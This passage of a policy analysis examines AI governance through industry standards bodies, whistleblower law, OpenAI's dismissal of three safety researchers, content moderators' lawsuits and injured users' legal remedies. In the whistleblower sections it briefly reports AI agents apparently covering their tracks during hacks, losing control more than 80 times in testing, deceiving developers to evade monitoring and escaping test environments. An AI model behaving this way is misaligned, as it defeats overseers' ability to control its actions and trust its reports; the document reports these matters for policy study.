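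Google's plan comes closest because it includes a federal supervisor. The Standards Authority would start with a narrower reach. According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language summary of The Information's reporting, Meta and many open-source developers are not expected to be in the first round of evaluations, but they could come under the Authority's standards later if their models became capable enough. The working group had not decided whether the body would test models itself. The existing industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, has also had gaps, since xAI was the only major frontier laboratory that did not belong to it, according to Lawfare.

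AI companies already share some risk, because a disaster caused by one company's model could bring harsh rules for all of them. But competitors could also gain the customers that company lost. Utilities in 1979 mostly had their own territories and rarely competed for customers, so they had less to lose by sharing what they knew.

A law could increase the exposure by pooling liability. Suppose six developers had to share equally any damage above $2 billion. If one company's model caused $14 billion of damage, the six would split the remaining $12 billion, so the five that did not build the model would each pay $2 billion. They would have a strong reason to ask about that model's safety before its release. The pool would have to include every developer able to cause such an accident. Otherwise the least careful might stay out, and the members would share only the damage caused by each other's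 models.

### Few firms, fast change and unsettled measurement

There are only a handful of frontier developers, so expelling one could remove a large part of the market. An AI body might therefore be much slower to expel a member than FINRA would be to expel one of its 3,200 brokers. Thomas expects competition to encourage enforcement, because each company will want its rivals inspected. That may happen, but a small group can also agree to go easy on one another. The Nasdaq dealers did this even though there were far more of them, and the economists caught them only because prices were public.

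A small group of competitors that sets rules and excludes others also risks breaking antitrust law, which *Governing AI Without Agencies* identifies as the main legal limit on private AI regulation. Thomas proposes that Congress exempt cooperation on safety. Until then, he suggests, the president could sponsor a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which can protect its members from antitrust claims. Federal agencies could then buy only from companies that followed the body's standards, which would put some pressure on developers to join.

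The small number of firms also affects how other countries see an American body. Frazier argues in an abstract on the Legal Theory Blog (*Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny*, 2026) that those countries may accept independent evaluation more readily than tests run only by the US government. Nguyen and colleagues expect allies to distrust a body that American companies pay for. Both could be right, since allies might distrust a purely government body as well as a purely industry one. That is a good reason to give allied governments seats on the American body.

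AI also changes faster than brokers' products or reactors do. A model could be replaced before a 240-day review of it ended, and a two-year cycle like INPO's would miss several releases. Frazier would let technical bodies update tests continuously and keep the slower procedures for decisions to punish a company or block a model. The change to MCAS suggests that developers should also have to tell their evaluators whenever they make a tested model substantially more powerful, for instance by giving it new tools, because the earlier results may no longer apply.

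Measurement is probably the hardest difference to overcome. An inspector can count a reactor's emergency shutdowns or compare a broker's accounts with its customers' money, but researchers have no settled way to measure how dangerous a model is. Nguyen and colleagues note that models quickly reach top scores on existing benchmarks and that published results often omit how uncertain they are. They propose that the new body certify companies' processes and continuous monitoring instead of a model's score on one day, and that it label its early findings provisional. But Boeing's delegated unit also worked under approved procedures, so an AI inspector should also test some models directly and ask the developer's engineers what worries them.

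## What workers can do when a standard fails

A developer's engineers will tell an inspector frankly what worries them only if they can do so without losing their jobs. Other workers see failures too. Contractors label the data that models learn from and remove violent or sexual content, often for an outsourcing firm in a poorer country. Employees in ordinary businesses may take instructions from a model or lose work to one. Under Bovens's definition of accountability, someone must give these workers information, answer their questions and face possible consequences, but few of them can count on all three.

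### Who may report what to whom

Until recently, an AI developer's staff had little legal protection if they warned about a danger that wasn't illegal. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help them, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

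California's SB 53 partly fills this gap. Under the text published by FindLaw, a frontier developer may not use a contract to stop a "covered employee" from reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or punish the employee for reporting it. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That might mean everyone who works on security or only a small safety team, and a court may have to decide. Other employees are protected only when they report a breach of the law.

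The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects far more people, and since 2 August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act. The AI Office opened a reporting channel on 24 November 2025. Workers can report anonymously in any official EU language and then answer officials' questions through a secure inbox.

| | SB 53 and California's general law | EU directive and AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| **Who has protection** | Covered employees for catastrophic dangers; all employees for breaches of law; no contractors | Employees, contractors, suppliers' staff, former staff and job applicants, and relatives who might suffer at work |
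| **What they can report** | A catastrophic danger or a breach of the law | A breach of the AI Act or of other listed EU laws |
| **To whom** | The attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate | The employer, a national authority or the AI Office; the public in limited cases, such as an imminent danger |
| **What the employer must do** | A large developer must run an anonymous channel, send monthly updates and brief its directors every quarter | Acknowledge an internal report within seven days and respond within three months |
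| **If the employer retaliates** | Once the employee shows that the report contributed, the employer must prove it would have acted anyway | The employer must prove that it had other justified grounds |

Because the directive works through the national laws of EU countries, an engineer in San Francisco would probably struggle to use it against an American employer, though they can still send the AI Office a report. The European code of practice offers a little more protection, since it treats not retaliating against workers who report systemic risks to the authorities as a sign of a healthy company.

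The Californian and European rules differ most when the standard itself is too weak. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the safety framework it wrote, so an employee can report a skipped test. If the framework never required the test, there may be no breach to report, and the employee would need reasonable cause to believe that the danger meets the law's threshold for a catastrophe. LawAI notes that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently fall short, whereas New York's existing whistleblower law covers significant harm to one person. In Europe, a worker can argue that a lenient limit breaches the AI Act's own duty to reduce systemic risks.

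Even the attack on Hugging Face is a doubtful case under the Californian definitions. In FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*, critical safety incidents include a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. The attack apparently caused neither. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring, but only outside a test designed to provoke this and only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents tried to cover their tracks during the summer's hacks, but lawyers could dispute whether that meets the definition.

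The official who receives a report also needs the power to act on it. LawAI worried that California's attorney general had no clear mandate to intervene unless a developer had broken the law. In November 2026 the attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. No court has tested these allegations yet. If they are true, an employee with a list of the incidents could have told the state more than it learned through its subpoenas.

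California's labour commissioner can fine a company that retaliates up to $10,000 per violation, which LawAI considers too little to deter a large developer. A lawsuit by the employee could cost the company much more, but the employee has to be willing to bring one.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI asked METR to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and METR published a detailed report in late August 2026. About a month later, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact; Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation; and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October.

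OpenAI has given a short public explanation for firing three safety researchers. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes the company as saying that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." OpenAI told NPR that the researchers had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company alleged a pattern of misconduct but gave no specific reasons.

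The researchers gave their own explanations on social media and in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*:

- **Korbak** says OpenAI told him that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR. It gave no examples and put nothing in writing. He says that talking to METR was his job.
- **Balesni** says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, and implied that he had leaked intellectual property. He denies it. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, and believed that senior colleagues supported his work.
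- **Wang** says OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting, and its IT department had failed to remove it when she asked. She says she clicked on a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

All three deny leaking to The Information, which had reported concerns about how well OpenAI could monitor its Astra model. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety before the company's near-term interests.

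Nobody outside OpenAI has enough information to settle the dispute. Wang's explanation does not involve METR, which fits OpenAI's statement that the problem was wider. But Korbak says METR was the only reason he heard. According to the letter, OpenAI was still developing its policies for the investigation "in real time". If so, the rules were less clear than OpenAI claims, although unclear rules would also make it easier to share too much in good faith.

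The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a pretext for giving outside evaluators less access. In an internal memo, an OpenAI research leader told staff that the company "strongly" agreed with the researchers' recommendations, which include keeping its public promise to embed outside auditors. OpenAI's later conduct may be better evidence than either side's statements. If METR or another evaluator gets the promised access and can publish what it finds, the researchers' fear will look exaggerated.

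SB 53 might not protect the three even if their account is entirely accurate. The law does not protect a covered employee's reports to an outside evaluator, so Korbak's messages to METR would not qualify. The three would need to show that they had also reported a danger or a breach of law to a manager or an official, and that this contributed to their dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. A judge would be unlikely to accept a general complaint about lost trust, so a lawsuit could lead OpenAI to give the detailed explanation that the public has not had. When deciding on temporary relief, the judge would also have to consider the chilling effect on other employees, which is the letter's main concern.

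OpenAI's remaining staff can turn to the oversight bodies that received the letter. These bodies can question managers, but they are part of the company. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that 20 House Democrats had asked Sam Altman to protect whistleblowers and to maintain a pause on the company's models until independent oversight exists. As members of the minority, they could not compel an answer. Their party takes control of the House in January 2027, when its committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas.

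In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) argues that the dismissals show the danger of leaving oversight to the companies. Koch helps AI whistleblowers and so starts with some sympathy for the researchers, but the argument does not depend on their innocence. The White House Accord relies on an internal safety team to find failures, but it does not prevent a company from dismissing the team's members without a public explanation. Congress was still considering federal whistleblower protection in August 2026. One bill, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover contractors as well as employees.

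### Content moderators and data labellers

SB 53's whistleblower protections do not cover contractors, even those who do safety work. LawAI points out that developers often hire contractors to run evaluations and to attack models in search of faults. San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections* reports that early drafts of the law mentioned contractors.

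Data labellers are further from the developer, but its safeguards depend on their work. Developers train a filter for violent text on examples that people have read and labelled, so rushing or mistreating those people may make the filter worse. In January 2023 Time magazine reported that the outsourcing company Sama had paid workers in Kenya less than $2 an hour to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI.

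Sama also moderated Facebook posts for Meta, and that work led to the best-documented lawsuits:

- **May 2022.** Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, sued Meta and Sama in Nairobi. He alleged exploitation and said that Sama had dismissed him for trying to organise a union.
- **February 2023.** Kenya's employment court rejected Meta's argument that a Kenyan court could not hear a case against it.
- **March 2023.** A group of 43 moderators, which later grew to more than 180, sued Meta, Sama and Majorel, the firm taking over the work. They challenged their mass redundancy and alleged that Majorel had blacklisted them.
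- **June 2023.** A judge provisionally found that Meta was the moderators' main employer and ordered the companies to provide psychiatric care.
- **October 2023.** Settlement talks collapsed.
- **September 2024.** The Court of Appeal dismissed Meta's appeals, so both cases could go to trial.
- **December 2024.** The moderators' lawyers filed medical reports that diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 of them.

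In mid-2025, more than three years after Motaung sued, the moderators were still waiting for a judgment on compensation. Their important gain was that companies that outsource moderation can no longer assume Kenyan courts won't hear cases against them. But in December 2024 President William Ruto promised outsourcing companies a change in the law so that nobody could take them to court again, and a Senate bill would have shielded their foreign clients.

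American moderators got a faster result. One of them sued Facebook in September 2018, and in May 2020 the company agreed to pay $52 million to more than 10,000 current and former moderators. It also agreed to provide more counselling and to let moderators mute videos. The settlement did not give moderators any say over what Facebook allowed on its site.

The Kenyan workers have also begun to organise. On 1 May 2023, more than 150 people who had worked on AI and content moderation for Facebook, TikTok and OpenAI voted in Nairobi to form the African Content Moderators Union. Kenyan data workers launched the Data Labelers Association in early 2025, and 339 people joined in its first week. In April 2025, moderators' unions from several countries formed a global alliance with UNI Global Union, a federation of service workers' unions. These groups can compare contracts and support members who complain.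 They have no collective agreement with a major AI developer. A developer could move the work to another supplier or country if one group demanded too much.

Supply-chain law could give labellers a claim against the developer itself, although the EU has weakened its main supply-chain law. Its 2024 due diligence directive requires large companies to look for serious harm to people in their supply chains and to prevent or end it. Under a December 2025 deal between EU lawmakers, this duty will start only in July 2029. It will cover European companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, and foreign companies with that much turnover in the EU. These companies must still offer a complaints procedure that workers and unions can use. The deal removed the EU-wide rule on civil liability, so a labeller's right to sue will depend on national law.

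Germany's supply-chain act already applies to companies with at least 1,000 employees in the country. Workers at these companies' suppliers can use the companies' complaints procedures, and a German union can sue on behalf of a worker whose basic rights are at stake. In September 2025 the German government proposed to end the reporting duty and limit fines to serious breaches, but to keep the complaints procedure.

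People in the EU who label data through an online platform may gain more from the Platform Work Directive, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026. The directive treats them as employees by default if the platform controls their work, and gives them the right to have a person review important automated decisions. It does not cover labellers who work outside the EU, such as those in Nairobi.

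### Employees who work under a model

The AI Act requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work. High-risk systems include software that allocates tasks according to people's behaviour, monitors their performance or recommends whom to dismiss. This duty has been postponed until December 2027. It does not give workers a right to refuse the system, and a general notice may not tell them how the system scores them. The Act lets EU countries keep laws that are more favourable to workers.

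German law gives employees much more power through works councils, which all employees at a workplace elect, whether or not they belong to a union. An employer needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor behaviour or performance. The courts consider what the technology can do, so an employer can't avoid the rule by promising not to look at the data. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair makes a binding decision. A council can ask a court to stop an employer that goes ahead without its agreement.

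Since June 2021, German law has also presumed that a works council needs an outside expert when it has to assess AI. The employer pays the expert but must still agree to the choice of person and the fee. With an expert's help, a works council can find out what the system records, question the employer about it and refuse consent. This arrangement meets every part of Bovens's definition of accountability.

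However, the council's power depends on the employer being able to monitor staff. In January 2024 Hamburg's labour court refused to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts in a web browser. The employer could not see what they typed, so the court found no monitoring that the works council could control. An unreliable model might still have given those employees bad advice. If a company replaces a department with a model, the council can usually obtain compensation for the people who lose their jobs, but it can't veto the cuts. Many German workplaces, especially small ones, have no works council at all.

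American workers mostly depend on what their union can negotiate. The union at the news organisation Politico won a contract in 2024 that required management to give 60 days' notice and bargain before introducing technology that would materially affect members' jobs. The contract also required any AI used to gather news to have human oversight and meet the publication's ethical standards. In August 2024 Politico began publishing AI-written summaries of live political events, and it later launched a tool that wrote reports for subscribers. The union complained that management had given no proper notice and that the products contained errors that editors would not have accepted from a journalist.

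An arbitrator heard the case in July 2025 and ruled in November that Politico had broken the contract with both products. The decision is good evidence that a union can enforce an AI clause, because the arbitrator held AI output to the same standards as human work. But the ruling came 15 months after the first summaries appeared, which is a long time when a newsroom may change models several times a year. It also binds only Politico, so the company that made the underlying model, which had not signed the contract, did not have to fix anything.

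### Trade secrets and security

Employers have good reasons to limit what workers disclose. A researcher who publishes how a model escaped from its test environment may help an attacker repeat the escape, and leaked model weights could do even more harm. Competitors would also like to know how a developer trains its models. OpenAI said of the dismissals that it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust." If staff pass confidential documents to outsiders whenever they think it wise, managers may tell the safety team less.

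This argument supports limits on who may receive sensitive details, but not a ban on reporting them. US federal law protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected breach of the law. The EU directive also protects workers who must reveal trade secrets to report a breach. German works councils and their experts can study an employer's systems because they have a legal duty of secrecy. The promise OpenAI wanted from Kokotajlo, by contrast, would have stopped him from criticising the company even if he revealed no secrets.

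Secrecy rules work badly when workers can't tell what they forbid. Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to write down how its staff may work with outside safety organisations. This would also help the company, which could then cite the rule that someone had broken. Legislators could add accredited evaluators to the list of people to whom workers can make protected disclosures under SB 53, with the same duty of confidentiality that binds officials. Evaluators would need protection too, since SB 53, as LawAI notes, gives them none if a developer retaliates against them.

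### Which remedies can change a standard

Union representatives on standards committees can try to change a standard's text. The remedies below apply after a standard fails, and most address only the particular breach.

| Remedy | Who can use it | What it can achieve | Effect on a safety standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Report to the AI Office** | A provider's staff and contractors | An investigation and an order to reduce a risk | Can change one provider's tests or limits |
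| **Report to California's attorney general** | Developers' employees | An investigation or a lawsuit | Can change one developer's practice through a court order or settlement |
| **Retaliation claim** | Employees whom a developer punished for a protected report | Damages or a temporary court order | None; remedies an individual breach |
| **Lawsuit over outsourced work** | Moderators and labellers | Compensation, medical care, better conditions | None; remedies a breach of workers' rights |
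| **Supply-chain complaint** | Suppliers' workers and unions | A response from the company and possibly a penalty | None for models; can change working conditions |
| **AI Act notice, from December 2027** | Employees and their representatives | Information before a high-risk system starts | None |
| **Works council's consent** | Elected councils in Germany | A halt, or binding conditions on use | Can change the workplace's rules but not the developer's |
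| **Arbitration under a union contract** | The union that signed it | A ruling that the employer broke the contract | None; remedies a breach, though the next contract can set a stricter workplace rule |

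## What users can do when a standard fails

An injured user usually knows only the name of an app, not who wrote the safety test for the model behind it. For example, a woman might pay a monthly fee for a health assistant that a small software firm built on a large developer's model. She asks whether she can take two medicines together, it says she can, and she spends two weeks in hospital with kidney damage. The developer had tested the model's medical answers exactly as an industry standard required, and an external auditor had confirmed this.

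### Complaining to a regulator

If she lives in the EU, she can complain about the assistant to her country's market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems on sale there. Article 85 of the AI Act, reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, lets any person or company complain if they have grounds to think someone has broken the Act. Complainants need no specific interest in the case, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, so a neighbour or a patients' group could complain too.

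The authority can demand documents, order corrections and impose penalties, but it owes the woman little more than taking her complaint into account. Under European data-protection law, by contrast, an authority must tell a complainant about progress or the outcome within three months, and she can go to court if it doesn't.

She may also have trouble finding the right office. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reported that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would serve as their contact point. And she may struggle to name a rule that the software firm broke. If the assistant counts as a medical device, most of the AI Act's requirements for it start only in August 2028, although she could also complain under medical-device law.

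The fault may lie in the model itself, and only the Commission, through its AI Office, can enforce the rules for models. The Act gives the software firm an explicit right to complain to the Office about the model's developer, but gives users no equivalent. According to 高, the Commission has since opened a public complaint tool for matters that only the Office handles. Users can therefore complain to the Office, but they can't make it investigate.

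Her position would be simpler if she had used a product such as ChatGPT, because the Office supervises both the model and the product when one company makes both. With the health assistant, she would do well to complain to the national authority and ask the software firm to complain about the model. The firm has technical documents she lacks, but it may not want to antagonise its supplier. She could also go to a consumer organisation. EU law lets approved organisations ask a court to stop breaches of the AI Act and to order redress for a group of consumers, which is useful if many people received the same bad advice.

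An American user could complain to her state's attorney general or to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer-protection agency, but neither would act as her lawyer.

| | National authority (EU) | AI Office (EU) | State attorney general | FTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Subject of the complaint** | An AI system that breaks the AI Act | A model, or a product whose maker also built the model | Unfair or deceptive business practices | Unfair or deceptive business practices |
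| **What the office owes her** | To take the complaint into account | No right to a decision | Often a letter to the company asking for a reply; no duty to sue | A record in a database that investigators can search |
| **What it can obtain** | Corrections, withdrawal, penalties | Changes to a model, recall, fines | Court orders, penalties, sometimes refunds | Orders to change conduct; refunds in limited cases |

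In 2021 the Supreme Court limited the FTC's power to win refunds by ruling that the agency could not use its usual court procedure to get them. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children, but it did so as part of a study and did not accuse any of them of breaking the law.

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, in separate but coordinated suits, and Florida had already sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states mainly allege deception, saying the company claimed its products were safe when they were harmful, for example by giving dangerous medical advice. As evidence of false reassurance, the states cite an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. Iowa has added a separate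 claim over how OpenAI tested autonomous agents.

Lawsuits over false statements could make voluntary promises more useful to users than they appear. If a company breaks the White House Accord after telling customers that it complies, an attorney general can sue. Such lawsuits are much less useful against a company that truthfully says it met a weak standard, as in the case of the woman in hospital.

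### Compensation under Europe's new rules

Regulators' fines go into public funds, so a user has to sue to recover her losses. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will help her if the AI assistant she used went on the market after 9 December 2026 and her country has written the directive into national law. The directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, and lawyers have argued for decades about whether it covers software. A substantial update can count as a new product, so an assistant released in 2025 may later come under the new rules.

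She does not have to prove that anyone was careless. She has to show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires, and that the defect injured her. The claim would work like this:

1. She gives the court enough evidence to make her claim plausible, such as the conversation and her medical records. The court can then order the companies to disclose what they know, with protection for trade secrets.
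2. If a company refuses to disclose evidence, the court presumes that its product was defective. It presumes the same if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury.
3. If the technology is so complex that she would still find proof excessively difficult, she need only show that the product was probably defective, or that the defect probably caused the injury. The company can try to rebut this.
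4. If she wins, she can recover her full loss from the software firm. She can also recover it from the developer if its model was the defective component.

The last step matters because a small firm may have no money. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data, without a minimum or a cap. It does not cover savings lost through bad investment advice or a job lost through a biased assessment. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to prove negligence claims over AI, so people with those losses depend on national law.

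Compensation for bad advice may be hard to claim under product liability law. An Austrian newspaper once mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who did so had a toxic reaction. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product, and the new directive's preamble also says that information is not a product. The software firm will therefore argue that the assistant merely gave the woman information. She can reply that the software was defective because it lacked a check for dangerous combinations of medicines. Her argument seems stronger, since the assistant composed the answer for her and a safer design would have warned her, but the courts have not yet decided the question.

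### Raine v. OpenAI and the other American suits

American claims rest mostly on state law, and the leading cases concern deaths. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges, among other things, that the product was defectively designed and that OpenAI was negligent and failed to warn of the danger.

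OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused the death. It said the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had reported suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). A jury would have to weigh the warnings against the rest of the conversations, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline and still make things worse in the same exchange.

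The case has moved slowly. In February, the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) joined it with 11 others, over the objection of Raine's father, and paused them all until a single judge could take charge. That judge, Ethan Schulman, approved the plaintiffs' legal team in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026), which also names Microsoft as a defendant. By December there were 33 coordinated suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), and none appears to have reached a verdict.

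Much depends on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, because the maker of a defective product can be liable however careful it was, while a service provider is normally liable only if it was negligent. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a software-based service. A federal court in Florida rejected a similar argument in 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, another suit over a teenager's suicide, because the mother's claims concerned specific design features. The court also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech that the First Amendment protects. Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided the claims.

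National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) identifies two further obstacles. Developers may claim immunity under Section 230, a 1996 law that protects websites from suits over what other people post, though that argument looks weak when the company's own model wrote the words. The more serious obstacle is that plaintiffs in design cases often have to show that a safer design was feasible, which is difficult when no programmer wrote the specific instruction behind a harmful answer. They will need the developer's internal test results to show what another filter or training method would have done. If those results come out at trial, standard-setters can use them too.

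People who never used the model face a harder task. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

Damages take years, but a court can order a company to act within days. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. A San Francisco judge ordered the company to keep his account locked until a further hearing and to give her lawyers his chat logs, as Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reported. OpenAI had already suspended the account, so she probably gained more from the logs than from the order to keep it locked.

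California also lets users enforce one safety requirement themselves. Since January 2026, companies that run companion chatbots there have had to maintain a procedure for responding to suicidal users. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The woman with the health assistant could sue under this law only if a court counted the assistant as a companion chatbot, but legislators could add the same right to sue to other standards.

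### Does meeting the standard protect the developer?

In the woman's case, the developer's lawyers will argue that it did everything the industry standard required. American courts answered that argument in a case about two tugs. In March 1928 the tugs, one of them the *T.J. Hooper*, were towing coal up the east coast when a gale sank two of their barges. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so their masters missed the storm warnings. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, and the owner said it had followed normal practice.

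Judge Learned Hand ruled against the owner in 1932. He reasoned that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful device, so the courts have to decide what care requires. Some precautions, he wrote, matter so much that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission."

Meeting a standard is therefore evidence of reasonable care, but a jury may still find the developer negligent. The evidence is stronger if independent experts wrote the standard than if the developers wrote a test that all of them already passed. A plaintiff also needs to point to a precaution as definite as a radio. Here it could be a check against a database of drug interactions, if that check was cheap and would have caught the mistake.

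Following a standard helps a developer less when the claim is that a product was defective, because the claim doesn't depend on how careful the developer was. In a 2018 case about a Toyota pickup truck, California's Supreme Court held that jurors weighing a design's risks and benefits may sometimes hear about industry practice but are not bound by it. The new European directive gives a company a defence if a legal requirement caused the defect, but following a voluntary standard doesn't qualify. Even following a harmonised standard creates a presumption of compliance only with the AI Act. A company can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but that would be hard to argue if another developer's test had already found it.

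In a negligence case, breaking a standard hurts a company more than meeting one helps it. Skipping a required test is strong evidence of negligence, even if the company set the requirement itself. This gives developers an incentive to keep their internal standards vague. Hand's rule only partly removes that incentive, because a jury has to understand what a better standard would have required.

Legislators can change how much a standard affects injury claims. Texas courts already presume that a manufacturer is not liable for a design that met a mandatory federal safety standard covering the risk, though a plaintiff can overcome the presumption. California bill SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have given developers a defence against injury claims if a private body had certified their model. Such a clause would encourage certification, but it would also make an injured person's compensation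 depend on the certifier's standard. Legislators should not grant that protection if companies can write the standard and nobody can overrule them.

### Suing the people who wrote or checked the standard

The woman might prefer to sue whoever set such an easy test. William Snyder sued the American Association of Blood Banks after he contracted HIV from a transfusion during heart surgery in New Jersey in 1984. No direct test for the virus was yet on sale, but blood banks could have screened donors with a hepatitis test that many people with AIDS failed. The association, whose standards most blood banks followed, had advised against requiring it.

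A jury held the association 30 per cent responsible, and New Jersey's Supreme Court upheld the verdict in 1996. The court found that the association owed patients a duty of care because it had great influence over blood banks, had invited the public to rely on its standards, and could foresee that faulty standards would harm patients. The court also noted the association's interest in protecting its members from extra cost.

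Other American courts have been less willing to hold standard-setters liable, especially when members could ignore the standard. In 1987 a lower New Jersey court rejected an injured diver's claim against a swimming-pool association for this reason. By the same reasoning, the Frontier Model Forum would have a fair defence, because its guidance is not binding. The planned Standards Authority would be more exposed to lawsuits if developers had to follow its standards to keep their certificates. Fear of lawsuits could make such a body cautious about publishing a rough first version of a test, so it might reasonably ask for legal protection when it acts in good faith and gives its reasons. Such protection would be hard to justify if the body left out a test because its members disliked the cost.

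Users could also sue the auditor. Europe's leading case on certifiers arose after the French company PIP fraudulently filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification firm, had approved PIP's quality system and visited the company eight times in about ten years, always with advance notice. PIP went bankrupt, so Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000.

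In February 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that TÜV Rheinland, the certifier of PIP's breast implants, had no general duty to make surprise visits, test the implants or read PIP's business records. But once it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to find out. The Court left it to national law whether patients could recover damages. Germany's highest civil court rejected one patient's claim that June. In 2021 a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in a case involving about 2,700 women. EU rules on medical devices now require unannounced audits.

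An AI auditor's duty would similarly depend on what it had agreed to check and what it had seen. An auditor hired only to confirm that a developer ran its medical test could say that it never promised the model's answers were right. That defence would fail if the auditor had come across logs full of dangerous answers and kept quiet. Lawyers may therefore advise auditors to look at as little as possible. A law that sets a minimum scope for audits and requires random checks would prevent auditors from doing this.

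A user's options also depend on whether the audit is public. In 1969 a California appeal court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, whose seal of approval she said she had relied on. If a developer advertises an auditor's certificate, a user can make a similar claim against the auditor. But auditors under the White House Accord report to the company's board, and a user can hardly rely on a report she has never seen, so confidentiality protects the auditor as well as the developer.

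### Antitrust law and an alleged slowdown

Companies that write a standard together may also break competition law, and American buyers and competitors who lose money as a result can claim three times their loss. In the leading case, Hydrolevel, a small company that made a device to shut off boilers when their water ran low, had won a customer from the dominant manufacturer, McDonnell & Miller. A McDonnell & Miller executive sat on the committee that interpreted the boiler code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. He helped draft an apparently neutral question to the society, and the committee's chairman answered it in a way that made Hydrolevel's device look unsafe. Salesmen showed the answer to customers, and Hydrolevel's business collapsed.

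The Supreme Court held the society liable in 1982, even though it had not approved the scheme or gained from it. Its volunteers had acted with its apparent authority, and the Court wanted standards bodies to have a reason to supervise their volunteers. An AI standards body would run the same risk if a large developer's employee used a committee seat to have a rival's safety filter declared inadequate. Users would lose a cheaper or safer choice and would probably not learn why.

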